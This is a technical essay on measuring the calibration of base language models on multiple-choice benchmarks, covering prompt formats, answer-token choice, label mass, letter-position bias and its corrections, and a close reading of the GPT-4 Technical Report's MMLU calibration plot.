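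| HellaSwag (continue a passage) | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |

Many exam questions make no sense without their options, such as those beginning "Which of the following". In HellaSwag, by contrast, the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a passage, which a base model computes anyway, and lettering the options makes this harder. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) also found that no format was the most accurate everywhere.

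Although these figures measure accuracy rather than calibration, they limit what a calibration result can mean. A model that scores 34% on HellaSwag with letters could be perfectly calibrated by giving its answers about 34% confidence. Its letter probabilities would then match how often it answers lettered HellaSwag questions correctly, but they would be a poor guide to how well it can continue a passage. This matters less for MMLU, because letters are also the format in which models do best.

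### Solved examples, size and accuracy

Calibration on BIG-bench was usually good zero-shot and better with five solved examples in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues drew these examples at random from the test. For BIG-bench, the examples came from the same subtask as the question, but for MMLU they came from the whole test, so a physics question might follow solved questions on law and virology. Their few-shot MMLU results are therefore not quite comparable with results from the standard prompt, which uses five fixed examples from the same subject as the question.

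It is not settled why examples help calibration. They show the model that an answer label comes next and roughly how hard the questions are. They may also help the model use the answer letters at all, since Robinson and colleagues found that examples made every model's choices more consistent when the answer options were reordered, especially GPT-3's.

Larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases. This could again partly reflect the format, if small models have more trouble with lettered options. Nakkiran and colleagues later tested base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on open questions, which involve no letters. When the models answered directly, the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the others, and models under a billion parameters were remarkably well calibrated.

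Across BIG-bench tasks, higher accuracy was not noticeably associated with better calibration. To compare tasks with different numbers of options, Kadavath and colleagues rescaled each accuracy a by the chance level c, as (a − c)/(1 − c), so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. For example, one BIG-bench task asks which of five sentences fits a pair of emoji sequences, and PaLM's largest version scored 21.9% on it, which rescales to 0.02. A model with accuracy this close to chance can still be well calibrated if it gives each option a probability of about 20%.

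Noise could also easily hide a modest correlation between accuracy and calibration error on a plot of many tasks. By the noise-floor formula, a perfectly calibrated model would typically get an ECE of about 9 points on a task with 100 questions and ten bins. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, also found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error, but they compared 14 post-trained models, not tasks within one model.

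Small samples can't explain every bad result. In an appendix, Kadavath and colleagues plot curves for tasks they chose for having both many questions and fairly bad calibration. The pooled BIG-bench curve doesn't show these failures, because overconfidence on one task can cancel underconfidence on another within the same bin. A model can therefore have a good curve for BIG-bench as a whole and still be badly calibrated on individual tasks.

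### "None of the above"

A model can do well on an ordinary lettered question just by comparing the options. To test whether it could also judge each option by itself, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of every question (option D on MMLU) with "none of the above". This became the correct answer if the option it replaced had been correct, and was a wrong answer otherwise.

Replacing option D with "none of the above" lowered accuracy on MMLU very significantly and worsened calibration. The miscalibration was clearest in the curve for option D alone. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too seldom. Suppose the option is correct on 25% of questions and a model gives it an average probability of 10%. The model's probabilities for D are then 15 points too low on average, and those for A, B and C together are 15 points too high.

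The problem persisted with both five and 20 solved examples. If D is correct about a quarter of the time, "none of the above" would have been the right answer in around five of the 20 examples. That should have been plenty of evidence to correct the model if it had only misjudged how often the option is right.

Some of the damage may come from questions that don't suit a "none of the above" option. Kadavath and colleagues thought the replacement made sense for the vast majority of MMLU, but Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, found fewer suitable questions. They used GPT-4o to mark the questions that could take such an option, and on average only 73% passed in science and technical subjects and about 50% in the social sciences. One question that failed asks for the name of a certain stage of an unborn animal. When the correct answer, "a fetus", is removed,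 "an embryo" seems close enough to be right.

Yet the effect persisted after this filter. Tam and colleagues tested 28 models and found that accuracy fell by 30–50% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. When it was a wrong option, accuracy stayed close to normal. They measured confidence for only one model, GPT-4o mini, and found that it dropped by only 3 points on average. The models were mostly chat models that reasoned in writing before answering, so the results are only indirect evidence about the letter probabilities of base models. The models are also old by now, but the results show that the problem was not limited to Anthropic's models or to 2022.

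*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes one explanation in its title, close to what Kadavath and colleagues had suspected. Although its few-shot prompts included examples where "none of the above" was the correct answer, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini got more than 48.5% of the altered questions right. *None of the Others* (2025) used a similar option and found that accuracy fell by 10% to 92.5%. It suggests that models learned from their training text that such options are seldom correct.

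That second idea fits well with how base models become calibrated. If "none of the above" is the right answer to only 10% of the exam questions on the web that offer it, then 10% is a good starting probability for predicting web text, but too low for a test in which the experimenters have made it right 25% of the time. The idea doesn't explain why 20 examples of the new test made no difference.

### Judging one answer at a time

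Kadavath and colleagues then asked about single answers:

```
Question: Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?
Proposed Answer: Nitrogen
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

Anthropic turned each original question into two true/false questions, one proposing the correct answer and the other a wrong option chosen at random. Label A meant "true", so the probability the model gave to A was its probability that the proposed answer was true. On BIG-bench the 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It was wrong too often about answers it rated almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Results on MMLU were similar.

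So the model could judge an answer without seeing the other options, which makes its failure with "none of the above" more puzzling. Perhaps it struggles to make several such judgements at once. To choose "none of the above", it has to reject three options and combine those judgements into one letter before it writes anything. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

The True/False result also depends on the even mix of true and false answers. Suppose a model is calibrated on that mix. Among the answers it gives an 80% chance of being true, true answers outnumber false ones by four to one. If the model is instead given all four options of every question, there are three false answers for each true one. If its judgements stay the same, the number of false answers in the 80% group triples, the ratio falls to four to three, and only 57% of the group are true. Anyone using these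 probabilities to score every option has to correct for the different mix, or normalise across the options and measure calibration again.

Calibration was also worse when the proposed answer was the model's own. For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had each model write an answer and then asked it the True/False question about that answer. Zero-shot, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and lay close to 50% for typical answers, but they improved with 20 solved examples. A model's own answer is plausible to the model whether right or wrong, so it is harder for that model to judge than a wrong option written by an examiner.

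### Choosing a format because it calibrates well

When researchers try several formats and then report that the model is calibrated in the one that came out best, the result may reflect their search rather than the model, and that concern is fair here. Promising results in the Gopher paper led Kadavath and colleagues to experiment with a variety of multiple-choice formats, and their list of contributions credits one of them with early experiments surveying these formats. They don't report how many formats they tried or on which questions.

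Luck alone could not have produced the result, at least on the larger tests. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, sampling noise moves a model's ECE by 0.2 or 0.3 points, so picking the best of ten equally good formats would lower the reported ECE by about half a point at most. On a BIG-bench task with 100 questions, the same choice could lower it by several points.

The objection that the finding is narrow is harder to dismiss. The results show that the model is calibrated in a particular format, which is a weaker claim than that it is calibrated in general, since calibration failed with the default prompt and with "none of the above" as an option. To their credit, Kadavath and colleagues published these failures alongside the successes and stated the format condition in their abstract, so citing the finding without that condition overstates their claim.

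The lettered format still has some points in its favour. The original MMLU prompt also listed lettered options, and Gopher's researchers had used the format too, so it was not invented for this purpose. With it, the largest models were well calibrated on five quite different sources of questions, including the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. This would be stronger evidence if the paper stated that the researchers settled on the format before they looked at those tests.

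The best answer comes from later theory by Nakkiran and colleagues, who expect a base model to be calibrated when it can estimate its confidence before it starts writing, which is easy when the answer is a letter. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration when the model reasons at length first, because it can't yet tell where the reasoning will lead. They tested this on open questions by sampling 50 replies to each one, grouping the replies by meaning and taking the share of the largest group as the confidence. Base models were well calibrated whether they replied in a word or in a sentence. On mathematics problems, base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning. On the easier set, the most common answer was nearly always right, but its share of the replies was too low to match that accuracy.

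Those tests bear on the objection because they didn't use letters. Base models are also calibrated on their full answers when the evaluator adds up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer. This suggests that scoring a single wording of each option mainly mismeasures the model's confidence, and that lettered options are a convenient way to avoid the problem. It doesn't explain the poor calibration on questions with "none of the above", where the options are already lettered.

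Anyone repeating these tests can avoid most of the difficulty by choosing the format on one set of questions and reporting calibration on another, alongside results for the rejected formats. The format should also be the same for every question. Lee and colleagues train a classifier to choose between letters and answer text for each question, and they report substantial gains in accuracy. But the classifier's input includes the index of the correct answer, which isn't available when the answer is unknown.

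## Reading the probability of the answer letter

After writing the prompt, the evaluator has to decide which token counts as the answer "D" and how to treat the probability assigned to tokens other than the labels. The model may also favour certain letters regardless of which answers they stand for, and the evaluator can choose whether to correct for this. On the same model and questions, these choices can move the ECE from under 1% to several percent, and sometimes much further.

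### The space before the letter

Most tokenisers join a space to the word or letter after it. In Llama 3.1, an open-weight model family from Meta, the "D" that labels an option at the start of a line is token number 35. The " D" in "Answer: D", with its space, is token 423. These are separate entries in the vocabulary, and the model gives each its own probability. Which one the evaluator should read depends on where the prompt stops:

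```
Prompt stops at the colon        Prompt stops after a space

"Answer" ":"                     "Answer" ":" " "
next token: " D" (423)           next token: "D" (35)
```

Researchers use both versions, and the prompt printed in a paper doesn't always show which one they used. The prompt in the original MMLU paper ends in "Answer: ", with a space, yet *Mind the Gap* lists that paper among the studies that treat the space and the letter as one token.

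There is a case for scoring either the bare "D" or the joined " D", which includes the leading space. The bare "D" is the same token as the label in the list of options, so the model could copy it. The tokeniser produces the joined " D" when "Answer: D" occurs in ordinary text, so the model was trained to predict that token after the colon. A separate space followed by a bare letter is rare in training text.

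*Mind the Gap* compared the two on the Llama 3.1 8B base model, using all 14,042 MMLU test questions, normalised letter probabilities and ten equal-width bins. These are the zero-shot results for the original prompt and several variations:

| Prompt | Accuracy, "D" | Accuracy, " D" | ECE, "D" | ECE, " D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 63.9% | 2.58% | 0.50% |
| Labels in parentheses | 62.1% | 64.2% | 1.92% | 1.07% |
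| Numbers instead of letters | 62.2% | 62.2% | 1.94% | 1.94% |
| Space before each listed label | 61.9% | 63.3% | 1.86% | 0.74% |
| Options reshuffled (average of five orders) | 61.5% | 63.4% | 2.98% | 0.56% |
| Options before the question | 44.5% | 48.0% | 6.82% | 2.74% |

Reading the probability of " D" instead of "D" lowered the ECE on the original prompt from 2.58% to 0.50%. With five solved examples in the prompt, the ECE for " D" was 0.37%. The noise floor for this many questions and ten bins is about 0.8%, so the test can't distinguish these two lower figures from perfect calibration or from each other. The 2.58% is well above the floor. The ECE also fell for most of the other 14 models in the study.

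Putting a space before each label in the list turns those labels into joined tokens. If matching the answer token to the list mattered, this should have lowered the ECE for " D" and raised it for "D". Instead, the ECE for " D" rose slightly, within the noise, and the ECE for "D" fell. That favours the explanation from training text, but the numbered options don't fit it well. Llama 3.1 always splits a space from a digit, so a bare digit after a space is normal, yet the ECE with numbered options was still 1.94%.

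Reshuffling the options made little difference. Over the five random orders, the ECE for " D" stayed between 0.41% and 0.64%. Placing the options before the question worsened calibration far more than any other change, probably because a base model processes text from left to right and so processes every option without access to the question. Calibration also worsened when the model reasoned in writing before answering, which fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, but the ECE for " D" rose to 3.75%.

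In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) avoid choosing between "D" and " D" by adding their probabilities. This makes sense if the prompt stops at the colon, where either token would complete the answer. Reading only the bare "D" there is a mistake, because it measures the probability that the model writes "Answer:D" with no space, which is usually very low. Normalising the four tiny probabilities makes them look ordinary, so the mistake is visible only in the label mass.

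### Label mass and normalisation

Suppose a model gives the four letters raw probabilities of 0.12, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. Their sum, the label mass, is 0.24, and normalising by it gives 0.50, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08. The top answer stays the same, but the model's confidence in it goes from 12% to 50%.

A label mass of 24% is realistic. Müller and colleagues measured the average under four prompts, each with three solved examples:

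| Prompt | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Long instructions, ending "Correct Answer:" | 24% | 99% |
| No instructions, ending "The correct answer is" | 59% | 36% |
| Long instructions, ending "The label of the correct answer choice is" | 41% | 96% |
| Long instructions, answer between tags | 16% | 26% |

Base models put the most probability on the labels when the prompt had no instructions and read like ordinary text. Müller and colleagues instead used the first prompt for every model in their final results, because it had the highest average label mass across base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Their curves for base models therefore come from a prompt that suited those models poorly.

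The extreme case was Gemma 3 27B, a base model from Google. None of the labels was among its 20 most likely tokens on any of the 25,316 questions, under any of the four prompts. The software returned probabilities only for those 20 tokens, so Müller and colleagues had none for the labels and left the model out. The label mass need not have been zero, because four labels that rank below 20 other tokens can still have up to 4/24 of the probability between them, or about 17%. Müller and colleagues conclude that the model didn't understand the task, but such a complete failure is surprising in a model of this size, and a fault in the set-up could also explain it.

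Low label mass comes mostly from the prompt format and doesn't mean that the model is unsure of the answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* separates the effect of format from uncertainty by showing models the options without the question. On MMLU, this raised the total probability of the listed answers from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised that total by about 3 points and accuracy by about 12. With lettered options and one solved example, label mass was close to 100% for all six models in the study, three of which were base models.

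Label mass can rise while accuracy falls. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026) added random noise to the weights of a small post-trained model that had a label mass of 79% and an accuracy of 49%. One draw of the noise raised label mass to 94% but lowered accuracy to 39%. Another draw lowered label mass to 44% and accuracy to 33%.

Raw probabilities therefore look badly calibrated even when the model divides probability well among the options. With an average label mass of 24%, the average raw confidence can't exceed 24%. If the model answers 60% of the questions correctly, the raw ECE must be at least 36 points, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Müller and colleagues found that raw probabilities mainly reflected how well the model handled the prompt, rather than general uncertainty, which they had thought the probabilities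 might express. For the base version of Mistral Small 3.1, normalising substantially improved calibration on all four of their datasets.

But normalising also hides how little probability the model may give to the labels in total. Raw probabilities of 0.0012, 0.0006, 0.0004 and 0.0002 normalise to the same 0.50, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08 as before, although this model would almost never continue with a label. The normalised values apply only to the rare case where the next token is a label, and they may differ from what the model would favour when answering in its usual way.

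The missing probability may also belong mostly to one option. Suppose a model gives 0.10 to A, 0.30 to B, and 0.60 to writing out "Nitrogen", which is option B. Its total for nitrogen is 0.90, but the normalised figure for B is 0.75. Restricting the model's output to the four labels, as Müller and colleagues did in their final run, is equivalent to normalising and hides the same problems. Papers that publish an ECE should therefore also report the average label mass.

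### Preference for particular letters

Some models favour a letter regardless of the option beside it. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports this bias in 20 models, nine of them base models. On 1,000 MMLU questions with 250 correct answers at each letter, LLaMA 30B, an early base model from Meta, chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%. Its zero-shot accuracy on the whole benchmark was 53.1%, but rose to 68.2% when Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to A and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D.

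The simplest way to detect the preference is to compare each letter's share of the model's choices with its share of the answer key. Bhatt and Ivanova use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. For LLaMA 30B on the balanced questions, this distance is 0.12, so about 12% of the model's choices would have to move to another letter to even out the counts.

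Zheng and colleagues prefer a measure of bias that depends less on how evenly the correct answers are spread across the letters. They take all the questions whose correct answer is A, compute the share that the model gets right, and do the same for B, C and D. Their measure is the standard deviation of these four shares. For the Llama 2 base models, it was 23.0 points with 7 billion parameters but only 4.1 points with 70 billion. Five solved examples lowered these figures to 12.6 and 1.9. Examples can also change which letter a model is biased towards. LLaMA 30B was biased against C zero-shot and towards it after five examples.

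Newer base models also have the bias, but it seems fairly mild on MMLU. For the Llama 3.1 8B base model, Bhatt and Ivanova measured a total variation distance of 0.04 to 0.15 on MMLU, depending on the group of subjects, and 0.41 on a set of yes/no reading questions.

The preference for particular answer letters matters most when the model has little other basis for choosing an answer. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) tested base and post-trained models on census survey questions, which have no correct answer for a language model. All the models had a substantial preference for A. When averaged over every order of the options, the base models' answers were close to uniform, so most of their apparent opinions came from the letters and their positions.

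Zheng and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the labels themselves and less to the position of the options. The bias persisted when they shuffled the labels, so that the first option might be called C. It usually shrank when they removed the labels, though two of the three Llama 2 base models became slightly more biased. Removing the labels also means scoring the text of each answer instead of a letter, so the change in bias may not be due to the labels alone. Unfamiliar labels don't solve the problem. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols such as "œ" and "§" on three MMLU subjects, and the bias of Llama 2 7B rose by 12 points.

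### How a letter preference bends the curve

A letter preference can spoil calibration without changing a single answer. Zheng and colleagues assume that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to a prior for that letter multiplied by the model's belief in the option beside it. Suppose the priors are 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each of the other letters. On every question the model believes 50% in its favourite option and 16.7% in each of the others, and these beliefs are calibrated. Then:

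| Letter of the favourite option | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B, C or D | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The favourite is always the top answer, so accuracy is unaffected, but the curve now has one point below the diagonal and one above it. If the favourites are spread evenly over the letters, the ECE is 9.5 points. The fault is a preference for A, but someone looking only at the curve would conclude that the model is overconfident when fairly sure and underconfident otherwise.

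When the model is less certain, a bias toward one letter can change its top answer. Suppose that without the bias it would assign 30% to option B and 23.3% to each of the others. With the bias, its top answer is A at 38%, but A has only a 23% chance of being correct.

Within a bin, overconfidence in A answers can also cancel underconfidence in D answers. A low ECE, such as Llama 3.1 8B's 0.50%, therefore doesn't rule out a letter preference. Its stability when the options are randomly reshuffled doesn't rule one out either, because each random order still spreads the correct answers over all four letters. Plotting a separate calibration curve for each letter would reveal such a preference.

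### Correcting for the preference

One remedy is to ask each question four times, moving the options along by one place each time, so that every option appears once beside each letter. The evaluator then averages each option's four probabilities. In the example, the favourite option gets 0.67 once and 0.43 three times, for an average of 0.49, close to the model's actual belief of 0.50. This takes four times as much computation, and using all 24 orders would take 24 times as much.

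Zheng and colleagues also propose a cheaper method, which they call PriDe. It runs the four orders on only a small share of the questions, typically 5%, and uses them to estimate the letter priors:

prior(letter) ∝ exp( ¼ Σ log P(letter | order) ),

where the sum runs over the four orders. Each letter stands beside each option exactly once, so the content contributes the same amount to every letter and drops out. On the remaining questions, the evaluator divides each letter probability by its prior and normalises again. In the example, this means dividing 0.67, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.11 by 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, which restores beliefs of 0.50 and three times 0.17. The method needs no answer key and costs only 1.15 times as much as asking each question once.

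For the Llama 2 base models on zero-shot MMLU, Zheng and colleagues report these results, where bias is the standard deviation described above:

| Model | Uncorrected: bias, accuracy | Four orders averaged | Divided by prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0, 35.8% | 6.1, 46.6% | 5.5, 40.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.5, 50.8% | 4.5, 54.7% | 2.3, 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.1, 64.0% | 2.5, 66.6% | 5.7, 64.3% |

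Both methods helped the most biased model considerably, but dividing by the prior made the least biased one slightly worse. Dividing by the prior assumes that one set of priors fits every question, and when a model's real preference is small, the error from that assumption can be larger than the preference itself.

Averaging can greatly improve calibration when a model is badly biased. Khan and colleagues rounded the weights of their smallest model to 4 bits, after which it strongly favoured one answer position. Averaging over four orders of the answer options lowered its ECE from 33% to 9%.

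However, averaging makes an already calibrated model underconfident. Suppose the model's average confidence equals its accuracy in each of the four orders. After averaging, the probability of the top option can't exceed the mean of the four original top probabilities, so average confidence stays the same or falls, while accuracy usually rises. If Llama 2 70B had been calibrated in every order, with an accuracy of about 64% in each, its averaged answers would be underconfident by at least 2.6 points.

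The mean confidences that Zheng and colleagues list after averaging probably contain a processing error, so they shouldn't be used to judge calibration. All of them are below 0.475, the highest value possible if softmax is applied a second time, to probabilities instead of scores.

Later studies found less benefit from estimating priors. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3 base model to choose among listed options and found that PriDe had little effect on the model's sensitivity to option order. Bhatt and Ivanova subtract each letter's average log probability, estimated from 100 questions in which each letter is correct equally often. On MMLU, this changed the accuracy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model by less than a point in every group of subjects, and it slightly worsened the letter bias in social science.

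Corrections also have to be estimated separately for each model, prompt and dataset. Bhatt and Ivanova found that a correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about one in ten cases when it came from another model or prompt, and in about one in five when it came from another dataset. Contextual calibration, an older method, estimates the priors by asking a question with "N/A" in place of its content. It lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU by 9.5 to 14 points, so the model's preferences on a blank question are evidently a poor estimate of its preferences on real ones.

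These studies judged the priors by accuracy and by how evenly the model treats answer letters or option orders, so the priors' effect on the calibration of base models remains unclear. An evaluator who applies a correction should publish the ECE with and without it, because a claim about the base model's own probabilities must be based on the uncorrected figure.

### What to report

To reproduce an ECE based on letter probabilities, another researcher needs to know:

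- **The model version and the precision of its weights.** Rounding to 4 bits lowered the label mass of Khan and colleagues' smallest model from 79% to 57% and its accuracy from 49% to 35%. Rounding to 8 bits changed its accuracy by less than a point.
- **The full prompt, to the last character.** This includes any solved examples, the order of the options and whether the text begins with the model's start-of-text token, which Zheng and colleagues left out for all open-weight models.
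- **The ID numbers of the answer tokens.** If the evaluator added the probabilities of "D" and " D", the report should say so.
- **The average label mass and any normalisation.** If the software returns only the most likely tokens, the report should also explain what happened to labels missing from that list.
- **Any correction for letter preference.** The report should identify the questions used to estimate it.
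- **The error measure.** The report should state the questions tested, the bins and the type of ECE.

Even a fully documented result covers only one set-up, and Liu and colleagues recommend measuring performance over several option orders. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a broader test, in which Meta ran its Llama 3 base models on MMLU with different labels, option orders and answers in the solved examples, and with five different task prompts. If the letter probabilities are already recorded in such a test, computing an ECE for every variation takes almost no extra computation.

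## Checking a published plot: the GPT-4 base model on MMLU

The best-known evidence that base models are calibrated is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The report also gives few details of the calibration test, but readers can infer a good deal from the plots and the rest of the report.

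### The two panels

Both panels show reliability curves for the same subset of MMLU. The horizontal axis, "P(answer)", gives the probability the model assigned to an option. The vertical axis, "P(correct)", gives the share of options in each bin that were correct. A dotted diagonal marks perfect calibration.

The left panel, titled "model=pre-train", shows the base model, whose curve follows the diagonal closely. The right panel, titled "model=ppo", shows GPT-4 after post-training. PPO stands for proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. OpenAI printed an ECE of 0.007 on the base model's panel and 0.074 on the post-trained model's, so the values people usually quote are correct.

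### Four forecasts per question

According to the caption, the bins cover the model's confidence in each of the A, B, C and D choices. Each question therefore contributes four forecasts, three of them about wrong options. OpenAI reports that the base model answered 86.4% of MMLU questions correctly with five solved examples in the prompt. Suppose a calibrated model reached that accuracy on 1,000 questions by giving its top answer 99% on 700 of them and 57% on the other 300, with the rest of the probability spread evenly:

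| Probability given | Options | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 700 | 693 |
| 0.57 | 300 | 171 |
| 0.143 | 900 | 129 |
| 0.003 | 2,100 | 7 |

More than half of the 4,000 forecasts are for options to which the model assigned almost no probability. Only 7.5% are for uncertain top answers, which matter most to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. If the model were overconfident by 10 points on all 300 of those answers, the all-options ECE would be only 0.015. An ECE of 0.007 would be consistent with an error of nearly 5 points on them.

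OpenAI presumably computed the printed ECE from the plotted bins, which would make it an ECE over all answer options rather than only the top answers. This is uncertain because OpenAI gives no formula, and Kadavath and colleagues drew their curves from all options but computed ECE from top answers.

If GPT-4 spread its remaining probability evenly, as in the earlier 100-question example, its top-answer ECE would be twice the all-options figure, or about 0.014 for the base model and 0.148 for the post-trained one. These figures only illustrate the difference between the two measures and are not estimates for GPT-4, because OpenAI didn't publish how the model divided its remaining probability.

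The true error figures for top answers could be higher, because pooling all the options lets some errors cancel. Suppose that on some questions a model gives 46% to its top answer and 44% to the runner-up, but the top answer is right 36% of the time and the runner-up 54%. Both options fall into the 40% to 50% bin, where the average probability and the share correct are both 45%. The plot would show no error in that bin, although the model is overconfident in its top answers by 10 points.

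### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI doesn't say how many MMLU questions it used or which ones, how many solved examples the prompt contained, how it set the bins, or how many forecasts fell into each bin. It also gives no error bars or results by subject.

**The number of questions.** A small test would normally make the ECE look worse, because the noise floor is higher. Assume ten equal-width bins and a perfectly calibrated model with about 86% accuracy, which gives its top answer 99% on half of the questions and between 35% and 95% on the rest. Its all-options ECE would typically be:

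| Questions | ECE from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.027 |

On about 1,500 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would typically have a measured calibration error of 0.007, the figure OpenAI reported. If the subset was nearly all of MMLU, the base model had a real but tiny calibration error. If it had only 100 questions, the size of MMLU's smallest subjects, even a perfectly calibrated model would have been very unlikely to score as low as 0.007. The subset therefore probably had at least several hundred questions, unless OpenAI used very few bins.

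Without error bars, readers can't tell whether GPT-4's ECE of 0.007 is better than, say, 0.012. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) lists ECEs of 0.021 to 0.053 for three base models on MMLU-Redux, the rechecked version of MMLU. Each has a margin of error of about 0.01, which is larger than GPT-4's ECE itself.

The plot covers only a subset of MMLU, and the result could depend on how OpenAI chose it. A random sample would give the same result as the full benchmark, apart from noise. A selection of easy subjects would probably give a lower ECE, because when a model is nearly certain and nearly always right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is small. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the questions to improve the result, but readers can't check how they were chosen.

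Leaving out the results by subject can only make the model look better calibrated, because overconfidence in one subject can cancel underconfidence in another in the pooled curve. The same can happen across BIG-bench tasks.

Most forecasts from a model this accurate lie near 0 or 1. The plot doesn't show how many forecasts are in each bin, so a reader can't tell whether a point in the middle of the curve represents 20 forecasts or 2,000.

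OpenAI used five solved examples in the prompt for its main MMLU score and three for its tests in other languages, but it doesn't give the number for the calibration plot. Kadavath and colleagues found that examples usually improved calibration, so a plot made with five examples may show better calibration than the model has in zero-shot use. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-4*, says that the base model needs prompt engineering "to even know that it should answer the questions". The plot therefore shows the model's calibration with a particular prompt, which nobody outside OpenAI has seen.

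The most likely candidate for the prompt used to make the plot is the one OpenAI describes for its translated versions of MMLU. OpenAI took that prompt from DeepMind's Gopher paper. It begins with a statement that a highly knowledgeable AI model answers multiple-choice questions about the subject, then lists the options from A to D and ends in "Answer:". Kadavath and colleagues also took their lettered format from the Gopher paper, so the two best-known results on base-model calibration may come from similar prompts.

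OpenAI doesn't say whether it normalised the probabilities of the four answer letters to sum to 1, but the ECE limits how much difference this could make. Exactly 25% of all options are correct, and ECE can't be smaller than the gap between that share and the average probability given to an option. With an all-options ECE of 0.007, that average must be at least 24.3%. So even if OpenAI didn't normalise, the four letters together had at least 97% of the probability on average.

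Errors in MMLU's answer key work in the other direction, so correcting them might have given GPT-4 an even lower ECE. The gaps make the ECE's third decimal place and the model's calibration on particular subjects quite uncertain, but there is much less doubt that the base model was close to calibrated on the questions OpenAI used.

### Test questions in the training data

If a model has seen a test question and its answer during training, it can be confident and right without being good at judging its own knowledge. To look for such contamination, OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the test questions and the training data, then searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question. It counted a question as contaminated if at least one string matched.

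OpenAI checked 1,000 random MMLU questions and estimated that about 0.6% were contaminated. That is around six questions, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate between roughly 0.2% and 1.3%. OpenAI acknowledges that the method misses questions that are worded slightly differently in the training data. It can also flag questions whose answers never appeared in that data, because it ignores the answers and sometimes the options.

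At the estimated rate, contamination would barely affect the plot. Even if 10% of the subset had leaked and the model were perfectly calibrated on those questions, spreading the same total error over the other 90% would give an ECE of about 0.008. A much larger leak of reworded questions would be a more serious problem, and an exact-string search would not find it.

OpenAI found during its checks that portions of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, so it left the benchmark out of its results. It doesn't say which tasks leaked or how many. Leaving BIG-bench out was the right decision, but as a result OpenAI published no GPT-4 counterpart to Anthropic's BIG-bench curves, and the GPT-4 report's calibration evidence for the base model comes from MMLU alone.

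OpenAI also deliberately mixed in questions from the training sets of MATH and GSM-8K, two mathematics benchmarks, to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. This doesn't contaminate MMLU, but it does show that the "pre-trained" model was trained on some benchmark material as well as text collected without regard to benchmarks.

### Lost calibration and lost knowledge

Post-training made the ECE about ten times as large on the same questions. Chance can't explain a change of that size, since a calibrated model would typically have an ECE below 0.03 even on a 100-question test. But post-training didn't reduce the model's knowledge. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI used, the base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. The models wrote an explanation before choosing a letter, so these scores measure knowledge more directly than they measure letter probabilities.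 Post-training damaged the match between probability and accuracy. A model can lose that match and still be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, as Plaut and colleagues found in a study of chat models that included GPT-4 Turbo and a sample of 6,000 MMLU questions. The damage can also be fairly simple, since Kadavath and colleagues largely restored the calibration of an early Anthropic chat model with one temperature setting, which softens all of its probabilities by the same rule.

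### What outsiders have been able to check

OpenAI has not released the GPT-4 base model to the public, so outside researchers can't rerun the test behind the left panel. Later papers have reprinted the plot, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) reprints both panels and notes that they concern a multiple-choice test rather than the calibration of generated text, which the paper studies. Kalai and three coauthors reprinted them again in 2025 as evidence that base models are often calibrated. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. They call the panels "calibration histograms", but a histogram normally shows how many items are in each bin, and these plots show only accuracy. Neither paper adds new measurements of GPT-4, so both rely on OpenAI's original test.

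*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) separately measured GPT-4's calibration by plotting the probability of its chosen answer on official practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. This supports the idea that GPT-4's letter probabilities were informative, but it can't confirm the calibration error of 0.007 reported for the base model on MMLU. The study's curve covers only top answers, uses different questions, and compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 rather than the base model with the post-trained one.

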